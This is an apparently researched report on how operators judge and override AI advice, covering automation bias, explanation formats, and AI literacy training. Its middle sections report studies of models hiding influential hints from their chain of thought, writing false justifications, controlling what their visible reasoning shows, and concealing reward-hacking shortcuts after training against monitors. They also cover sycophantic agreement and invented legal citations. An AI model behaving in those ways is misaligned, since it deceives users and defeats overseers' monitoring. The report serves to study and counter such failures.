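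Professional training can lead people to override an AI too often. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI advising them was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only its verdict, tutors accepted wrong verdicts 66% of the time and the others 76%. But tutors also rejected more of its correct advice, and over the whole experiment they were right on 71% of cases, against 75% for the others. Without AI the two groups did about equally well, so the tutors' training seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI without making them better at the task.

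Some minimum competence probably does matter. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians written case histories of children who might have autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were still right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right. These results rest on only about ten diagnoses, far too few for a reliable figure. But someone who can't do the task without help has little chance of noticing when the AI is wrong.

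Confidence with technology is a poor qualification for overriding an AI, and may even be a warning sign. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the five answers correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, others that an AI had.

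When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair grade than those who thought it came from a colleague. The label made no measurable difference when the grade was too generous. The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clear among teachers who rated their own technological skills highly, younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' estimates overlap. Among the dermatologists, liking technology predicted neither trust in the AI nor how much they followed it.

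Knowing about AI has a less straightforward effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If operators behave the same way, an organisation that selects people who know a little about AI may get those who defer to it most. However, the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and trained operators may differ.

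A better predictor might be skill at working with AI, as distinct from skill at the task. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with a chatbot, and found that the two abilities were separate. People who were better at working out what others think and know got more out of the chatbot, but did no better alone. This suggests that an organisation shouldn't simply promote its best solo performers. But getting a good answer from a chatbot is different from deciding whether to reject a risk score, and someone good at one may not be good at the other.

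That leaves an operator's own record of overrides, but skill is hard to tell from luck in a short record. If 20 loan officers are each right in exactly half of their overrides, then after 20 overrides each, two or three of them will have been right at least 13 times through luck alone. A lender that gave those officers special rights would be rewarding luck. To tell an officer who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, the lender would need the outcomes of roughly 150 to 200 of her overrides. If she overrides the AI 70 times per 1,000 applicants, that takes more than 2,000 applicants.

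An organisation can shorten the wait by testing operators on old cases whose outcomes it knows, provided that the test includes the private information they would normally have. Good overrides depend on that information, which the AI lacks. The organisation should also choose people by their results on one set of cases and check them on another, as Angelova and colleagues did with the two halves of each judge's record, because operators who did well on the first set by luck will usually do worse on the second.

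### Everyone, proven operators or nobody

Suppose a lender has ten officers who each handle 1,000 applicants, and an AI that is right about 90% of them. Nine of the officers each make 30 right overrides and 40 wrong ones, like the untrained officer in the earlier example. The tenth makes 40 right overrides and 20 wrong ones.

| Who decides on overrides | Correct decisions out of 10,000 | Joint accuracy |
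|---|---|---|
| Every officer | (9 × 890) + 920 = 8,930 | 89.3% |
| Nobody | 10 × 900 = 9,000 | 90.0% |
| The skilled officer, on her own cases | (9 × 900) + 920 = 9,020 | 90.2% |
| The skilled officer, on everyone's disagreements | 10 × 920 = 9,200 | 92.0% |

Restricting overrides by the skilled officer's nine colleagues helps mainly by preventing bad ones. Letting her keep the right to override adds only 0.2 points, because she sees a tenth of the applicants. If the lender mistakenly gave the right to one of the other nine instead, accuracy would be 89.9%, barely worse than with no overrides. Sending her the cases on which her colleagues disagree with the AI produces the large gain. She would have 2,200 of these cases to settle, and the 92% figure assumes that she judges them as well as her own. She may not, if a colleague learned something in an interview and left it out of the file.

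The argument that restricting who may override the AI improves accuracy is strong when there is plenty of past data, one measurable goal and operators who mostly make decisions worse, as in the bail study. It is weaker when decisions have several legitimate goals. Bail judges in that city were supposed to consider only misconduct. A judge passing sentence may weigh other things, so an override that looks like a mistake by one measure may be right by another.

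Accountability is another reason not to restrict who may override the AI. It makes little sense to hold an officer responsible for a decision she can't change, and the applicant still needs someone who can correct an obvious mistake. Ordinary call workers noticed the faulty scores at the hotline, and many of those scores might have gone unchallenged if only proven experts had been allowed to object. For some systems, the EU's AI Act may require that someone be able to override the AI.

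Recommendations can weaken accountability even when everyone keeps the right to override. Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges risking less blame when they follow a recommendation and the defendant goes on to commit a crime. Judges who had no right to override would have a complete excuse for following the recommendation.

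A ban may also fail to stop overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, many of them officers who prepare risk scores for courts. In Virginia, these officers may formally override a recommendation if they give the court a written reason. Many admitted that they also influenced the result informally through the information they entered. For example, one risk factor was whether the defendant had a job, and one officer counted any work that filled 20 hours a week, even if the person didn't declare it for tax. Officers could still do this if formal overrides were banned, and it leaves no record to review.

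Most organisations would do well to separate the right to object from the right to decide. Every operator should be able to stop a case when the data are wrong or the system has plainly malfunctioned, because spotting these problems takes no special skill at prediction and missing them can do serious harm. Where the disagreement is about judgement, an operator without a proven record could write down what she knows that the AI doesn't and pass the case to someone with a proven record. The organisation can also set different rules for different kinds of case. The car-parts retailer could let all its buyers overrule the algorithm on new products and none of them on old ones, without finding out which buyers are best.

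## What an AI's explanations can and cannot tell an operator

An operator who is allowed to overrule an AI still has to work out whether its answer in a particular case is wrong. Many systems try to help by also showing a confidence score, the features that most influenced the prediction, a written justification, the working the model wrote before answering, quotations from sources, or arguments for both possible answers. Designers call all of these explanations. Some help operators catch mistakes, while others mainly make the AI more persuasive.

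### Why many explanations only persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's decisions. Adding explanations didn't make them any more accurate, but made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. AI systems are much stronger now than in 2021, but researchers have kept finding the same problem.

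An explanation that only persuades an operator to defer to the AI more often can look as if it has improved her judgement. Suppose an explanation leads the untrained loan officer to drop half of her 70 overrides at random. She now makes 15 right overrides and 20 wrong ones, instead of 30 and 40, and joint accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.5%. Her override precision is still 43%, so she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy rises only because she agrees more often with an AI that was already more accurate than she was.

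This makes favourable results hard to interpret. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22, including some of those 38, found that the format mattered, because some explanations added to clinicians' mental workload or made the AI seem more certain than it was.

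An explanation improves judgement when it lets the operator check the answer with less effort than solving the case herself would take. Suppose the officer needs ten minutes to assess an application from scratch, and would catch 60 of the AI's 100 mistakes by doing this for all 1,000 applicants. That is 10,000 minutes of work, or 167 minutes per mistake caught. Now suppose the AI quotes the line of a bank statement that its answer depends on, and checking that line takes two minutes and catches the same 60 mistakes. She then spends 33 minutes per mistake caught. If the explanation took 12 minutes to check, she would do better to ignore it. If it took one minute to read but contained nothing she could check, she would spend 1,000 minutes reading explanations without catching any mistakes.

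People seem more willing to check an AI's advice when checking takes less effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it. An operator who accepts advice unchecked may therefore be making sensible use of her time, and an easier way to check will help her more than a reminder to be vigilant.

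### Confidence scores and highlighted features

A confidence score can help an operator decide which answers to check, although the score itself gives her nothing to check. It must be well calibrated to do this, meaning that answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time.

A well-calibrated score can even justify an override by itself. If a default again costs five times as much as a lost customer, the officer should reject anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting. If the AI recommends approval with 80% confidence, the applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting, and she should reject him even if she knows nothing else about him. But if the score is too low, and 90% of such applicants repay, she should approve him. To tell which is true, she needs records of how often the system was right at each score.

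Reliable confidence scores are harder to get from language models than from older prediction systems, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. One common method runs the model many times on the same question and counts how often it gives the same answer. This measures consistency, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Even a good score doesn't account for information only the operator has, such as that an applicant lost his job yesterday.

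Operators may also mistake a chatbot's confident tone for a measure of how likely its answer is to be right. Chatbots tend to write fluently and assertively whether or not they are right, so the wording of an answer is poor evidence of its accuracy.

Highlighted features show which parts of the input most affected the output, for example as a heatmap over an X-ray or a list of the factors behind a credit decision. They're most useful when they show that the output depended on something that shouldn't matter. If the highlighted part of an X-ray is the hospital's label in the corner, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

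A sensible-looking highlight is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. A heatmap can cover exactly the right shadow on a lung while the diagnosis is wrong, because it shows which areas the model's output was sensitive to, not how the model interpreted them. The radiologist may supply the missing reasoning herself and then credit it to the software. Highlighting can also draw her eye away from a second abnormality. It did help in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, but that used short hotel reviews, where highlighting is easier to check than on a scan.

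### Comparing evidence, verdicts and debate

The most useful comparison comes from Google DeepMind, which relies on human raters to check what its models write. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same job by breaking each sentence into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%.

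The AI's confidence score, based on up to 50 runs per sentence, was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data they tested it on.

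They then tested ten conditions, with different raters in each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a "debate" with full arguments for and against the sentence being accurate. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences in some of these conditions. Where the paper's text gives no percentage, the table gives the direction of any statistically clear difference from working without help.

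| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
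| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from a little under 70% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it, and their losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled the gain. Raters who saw a confidence score next to the verdict still did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, even though every verdict in this set had a confidence of 62% or less.

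Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence may remain useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees the AI's verdict first can simply agree with it, but one who sees only the quotations has to draw her own conclusion, which may be better.

Quoted evidence also has a drawback, which is that raters can rely too little on the AI. Raters who saw only the evidence were wrong on about 21% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 14% for raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict. This under-reliance matters more when the AI is usually right, and some other displays did better than quoted evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. An organisation could therefore show evidence alone on uncertain cases and add the verdict on the rest, but in the DeepMind study this mix did no better than a single display, probably because the AI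 alone still beat assisted raters on the confident cases.

In a follow-up, 264 people rated sentences with quoted evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and the AI to 91.3%, better than either alone. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. When the researchers later tested the more practised raters, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer measurably helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A display that helps new operators may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

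These quotations were also more reliable than the ones most operators will see, because the researchers guaranteed that each came from the page cited. An ordinary chatbot may invent its sources. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a chatbot had invented. Genuine quotations can mislead too, because the AI chooses which to show. A quotation saying that a drug is safe may come from a page that also lists the patients who should never take it.

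Debate avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. The setup may partly explain this. The researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, and the debate display had twice as much text as the next longest, so many raters may have stopped reading. Earlier research on showing people arguments for and against a claim similarly found less over-reliance but more under-reliance. Setting two arguments side by side can make a one-sided question look evenly balanced. Debate seems to help mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as a document she has no time to read.

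### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still give reasons that are true and convincing. Suppose a lender's AI recommends rejecting an applicant because of his postcode, but its written justification cites his short time in his current job. The officer checks his employment record, finds that he did start recently, and accepts the recommendation without learning that the postcode decided the case.

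An explanation's faithfulness matters less when the operator can settle the case from the evidence. A rater who finds a reliable source that contradicts a sentence doesn't need to know how the AI reached its verdict. Faithfulness matters more when she uses the explanation to learn how the system works, such as where it tends to fail, because an unfaithful explanation will mislead her. It also matters when the real reason for the verdict would be unlawful or unfair.

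Language models can produce two kinds of text that look like reasons. One is a justification written after the answer, which may have little connection with how the model reached it. The other is a chain of thought, the working a model writes before its answer. Because the model uses this text to produce the answer, it should be a better guide, but it can still leave out factors that influenced the answer.

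In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions to test whether models would mention them when explaining their answers. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises the results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often gave false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

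Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The low percentages may therefore exaggerate how unfaithful chains of thought are. But an operator still has to see the hint mentioned to know that it affected the answer.

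Operators often don't see the full chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the access to reasoning that the main vendors offered in May 2026. OpenAI provided only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary written by a model, and for some of its models showed neither by default. An operator who reads a summary depends on both the original reasoning and the model that condensed it.

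### Why visible reasoning is becoming less informative

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing its steps down. By late 2026, models could do much more without writing. That December, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

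In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Earlier models in the tests could only manage problems that would take about six minutes or less. So a short chain of thought no longer shows that a problem was simple, and an answer with no visible working may rest on many steps that the operator cannot inspect.

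Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that no leading model followed instructions about its chain of thought more than 15.4% of the time. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out content they were told to omit, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

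In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study for OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) give reasons to expect both trends to continue. Models that predicted text better before further training could also reason better without writing. Training by trial and reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

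A training error at Google shows how a model's reasoning can look cleaner while its behaviour doesn't improve. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty meant for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without really doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the error, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest.

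Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google says it avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. An organisation choosing a system could ask its vendor whether it also avoids this.

Reading an AI's chain of thought can help a reviewer catch problems, but it can also make the reviewer miss more of them. OpenAI found in an earlier evaluation that monitors that read the reasoning caught much more than those that saw only actions and final answers. But in an AISI simulation that Exame describes, one OpenAI model reviewed records of another's actions and missed 19% of the violations. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and the reviewer was a model, so the result may not carry over to people. The DeepMind raters, however, similarly did worse on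 the AI's mistakes when they could read its reasoning and verdict together.

An operator therefore learns much more from a chain of thought that contains an invented fact, or a statement that the model guessed, than from one that looks clean. Even when it looks clean, she still has to check the answer.

### What training should teach about each kind of explanation

Training should give operators something specific to do with each kind of explanation, because warning them that the AI can be wrong is not enough. The DeepMind raters read several warnings that the assistant's evidence and verdicts might mislead them, but still over-relied on it. The advice below follows from the experiments on displays, which didn't test whether teaching this advice to operators works.

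| Explanation | What to teach |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | Look up how often the system was right at that score on the organisation's own past cases. Then allow for the cost of each mistake and for anything the AI wasn't given. |
| Highlighted features | Look for a highlighted feature that should be irrelevant, and examine the parts that aren't highlighted. |
| Written justification | Find the claim that would change the answer if it were false, and check it against the file. Ignore the tone and length. |
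| Working before the answer | Treat an error or an admitted guess as a reason to investigate. Don't treat clean working as a reason to skip the check. |
| Quoted evidence | Open the source, read the text around the quotation and look for evidence that the AI left out. |
| Arguments for both sides | Compare the evidence behind each argument. Don't assume that two arguments mean even odds. |

Practice cases should include wrong answers with convincing explanations and right answers with clumsy ones. If every wrong answer in the course has an obviously bad explanation, operators will learn to judge the writing instead of the answer. Trainers should score the two kinds of case separately so that they don't mistake general suspicion for skill.

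## What general AI literacy courses achieve

A general course on AI is the easiest training for an organisation to arrange, because one course can serve every department whatever software it uses. In experiments, such courses have increased people's knowledge of AI and their scepticism towards it more clearly than their ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is what an operator needs when disagreeing with an AI.

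### What a typical course covers

Most courses explain how models work and where they go wrong, then teach people to write prompts and check the output. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop of this kind at a French middle school. Pupils learned how a language model generates text, why its answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why fluent writing is no reason to accept them. Small groups then practised with a goal and a ready-made prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

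Courses for professionals can be much longer. Physicians in two Pakistani trials had taken 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to critically evaluate their output. According to Zeltser's *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, workplace courses often cover data privacy, acceptable use and intellectual property. Employers also tell staff that they are responsible for verifying what the AI produces.

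In a survey of 2,000 British workers, only 24% verified AI answers and 35% had received no AI training (Cawley, 2026, *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*). O'Reilly, which commissioned the survey, sells training. The figures don't show that a course would make checking more common.

### What trained physicians still get wrong

Researchers at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran both Pakistani trials. In the first, published in Nature Health as *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Graders scored the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

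Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average they would have scored higher by copying its answers. But copying every answer would have lowered their scores in the 31% of cases where, LUMS reports, they outperformed it. These cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seems to have missed.

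The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in NEJM AI. It tested whether trained physicians would notice planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers deliberately put into AI output. All 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, the researchers meant the errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

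Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. They were also less likely to put the correct diagnosis first, by 18.3 points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations. If the errors did no harm on the other three, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on each case with flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

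So these physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training that included practice in judging AI output. Medical students had similar trouble in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026). They heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised diagnosis with a chatbot, but did not reliably recognise whether its influence was helpful or harmful.

Neither Pakistani trial measured the effect of the course, because every participant had taken it. The first measured the effect of access to GPT-4o, and the second measured the effect of errors in its advice. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained physicians using the same AI.

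*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a notice for a talk by the trials' lead researcher, attributes the 27.5-point gain to the training. It also describes the comparison group in the second trial as unassisted, though those physicians had error-free AI advice. Everyone in that trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The first trial can be compared with an earlier American one, though this may not solve the problem. In the American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the physicians had no explicit training in prompting. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The Americans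 therefore gained about an eighth of the model's advantage over unaided physicians, while the Pakistani physicians gained about 70% of the model's advantage in their trial, or 27.5 points out of 39.

Training may explain part of that gap, but the doctors' unaided scores also differed, at 74% in the American trial and 42.6% in the Pakistani one. Doctors who find the cases hard may defer to an AI more readily whether or not they have taken a course. AcademicJobs' *Cheap AI Chatbots Transform Medical Diagnoses in Low-Resource Areas* reports that the gains in Pakistan were largest among doctors with less than eight and a half years' experience.

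### Experiments on the teaching itself

Researchers were studying the effects of AI literacy teaching before ChatGPT appeared. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how machine learning lessons affect the way people without technical training rely on a model. More recent experiments vary in what they teach and measure, so success in one can mean something very different from success in another.

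In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how a language model works by having them act as one. In steps that follow the main stages of a model's training, participants first predicted the next word in a text, then imitated example answers to questions, and finally chose which of two acceptable answers would earn the higher reward. After each answer, they saw their score change and read a short explanation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

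The 274 participants then rated their own AI literacy on a scale from 10 to 70. Those who had done the role-play averaged 55.2, and the control group averaged 51.4. This is a modest gain in how much people thought they knew, and knowing more may not change what they do. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), an online experiment, people followed a wrong machine recommendation even though they could usually do the task unaided, could see that the system had very low confidence, and knew enough to understand what that meant.

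Fan and colleagues went on to test behaviour. Each participant chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel. The role-play reduced the AI's odds of success by 42%. For example, if the AI persuaded half of the control group, it would persuade about 37% of the trained group. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

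This looks more like general scepticism than better judgement. The AI's success rate fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity, Save the Children. Fan and colleagues see a sign of discernment in the amounts people paid. Among those the AI persuaded, trained participants gave more to the charity than the control group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But the lesson also changed who was persuaded, so these averages compare different kinds of people. None of the three situations had a correct answer to score people's judgement against.

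Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, used tasks with correct answers to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They asked 60 people with little experience of chatbots to rank items by their usefulness in imagined survival situations. Participants ranked the items, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. They did this twice before training and twice after.

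All participants watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree with people. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other was trained to counter sycophancy by keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. After this training, GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at exactly the same rank, but no less likely to include it somewhere in its list. Final rankings didn't measurably improve in either group, though the study had so few participants that it could have missed a small benefit.

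The study also found that people who began with worse rankings got worse advice. If an operator tells a chatbot her opinion before asking for its answer, it may repeat her mistake and argue for it, and she may take this for independent confirmation. If a loan officer asks "This applicant looks too risky, doesn't he?", the chatbot's agreement is weaker evidence than if she had supplied only the file. Prompting lessons can teach operators to ask before giving their own opinion, even though in this study the lessons didn't make final decisions more accurate.

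Puppart and Aru reported an equally discouraging result in their 2025 paper, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The failure of one short lesson doesn't rule out a better one, but it is a reason not to assume that explaining AI's faults will lead people to reject its mistakes.

The French school workshop offers the best evidence that a general course can improve judgement. Two days after the workshop, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that three of the prompts left out important information.

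| | Control group | Workshop group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Pupils' acceptance of poor prompts fell by 15 points and their acceptance of good ones by 5. This suggests that the workshop did more than make pupils suspicious, since suspicion alone should have lowered both by similar amounts. Clerc and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference, but the pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good, and their final answers got slightly higher marks.

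The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. Spotting a poor prompt is easier than spotting a wrong diagnosis, and the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. Still, its method fits Bainbridge's view that people need to practise using knowledge and see whether it works. The pupils rehearsed a routine on other subjects and then applied it to science. Their answers to questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did.

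### Why a general warning can make decisions worse

Suppose the untrained loan officer from the earlier example takes a course whose main message is that AI makes mistakes. Before the course, she followed the AI in 150 of her 220 disagreements with it, and it was right in 120 of those cases and wrong in 30. The course makes her more suspicious but no better at telling when the AI is wrong, so she now overrides it in a fifth of each group.

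| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong overrides | 40 | 64 |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 60% |
| Joint accuracy | 89.0% | 87.2% |

She has corrected six more of the AI's mistakes but rejected 24 more correct recommendations, so her decisions have got worse overall. An evaluation that tested her only on wrong advice would make the course look successful, because she now keeps her own correct answer 60% of the time instead of 50%. The problem grows as AI improves, because someone who doubts good and bad advice alike then rejects more good advice for each mistake she catches.

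People who often override an AI may already reject too much good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested displays rather than training, and its participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. The AI was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. A general warning about AI could easily lead to more of these mistaken overrides.

Extra suspicion can still help when one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. If a default cost five times as much as a lost customer and all 30 of the officer's new overrides were rejections, the lender would come out slightly ahead, saving 30 units and losing 24. But a course that only teaches her to be careful doesn't teach her to apply the extra suspicion only to approvals.

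Suspicion is also hard to keep up. Zeltser compares "be careful with AI" to the old security advice to be suspicious of links, which failed because people had to click on links all day to do their jobs. He recommends telling staff when to ask for help, for example when an AI tool suggests getting around a normal procedure. Research on the Pakistani physicians has moved in a similar direction. A third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested nudges on people who already had training.

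### The best case for a general course

A general course can prevent some kinds of harm without making employees better at judging AI advice. Employees can learn not to paste a customer's medical records into a public chatbot, and to look up every source the chatbot cites before sending a document to a court. They can learn that a high-value payment needs a second person's approval even when an AI recommends the payment. These rules work even when an employee can't tell that an answer is wrong.

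General AI literacy courses can also correct specific false beliefs, such as that a language model's explanation always shows how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that courses could give people plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform.

A shared vocabulary makes it easier for an organisation to learn from mistakes. If one loan officer reports that the AI "went strange" and another that it "got confused", a reviewer can't tell whether they saw the same fault. If both officers know the difference between an invented fact, an outdated fact and a correct fact that the AI misread, the reviewer can see from their reports when one of these errors keeps happening. Staff who understand the terms can also ask a vendor better questions, such as how often the system is right when its confidence score is 80%.

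People who have never used a language model may also need some instruction before they can get much out of one. The Pakistani physicians did far better with GPT-4o than without it, and their course may well have contributed, though the trial can't show how much. If an organisation's staff ignore a good system, getting them to use it competently could improve decisions more than teaching them to catch its rare mistakes.

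Stopping at the basics carries some risk, since the people most prone to automation bias in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were those who knew a little about AI. Horowitz and Kahn didn't follow anyone through a course, so their experiment doesn't show that a short course would cause this bias. It is still a reason for organisations not to let people overrule an AI, or work without supervision, just because they have attended a course.

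A radiologist also can't learn from a general course which scans her software misreads. An organisation with 20 hours for training should therefore probably spend a few of them on the basics and most of the rest on cases from the system its operators will use.

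## Teaching operators where a particular system fails

Trainers building a course around one system first have to find out where it fails. They need past cases that include the operator's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer. They look for groups of cases where either the operator or the AI clearly does better, and describe each group in words that an operator can apply to a new case. Operators then practise on examples from each group, with feedback, and take a test on cases they haven't seen.

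A lender could do much of this with a spreadsheet. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search and the descriptions, then tested the resulting lessons on volunteers (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*). The lessons helped people spot traffic lights in blurred photographs but didn't help them answer exam questions. The reasons for that failure help show which lessons are worth teaching.

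### Finding the groups

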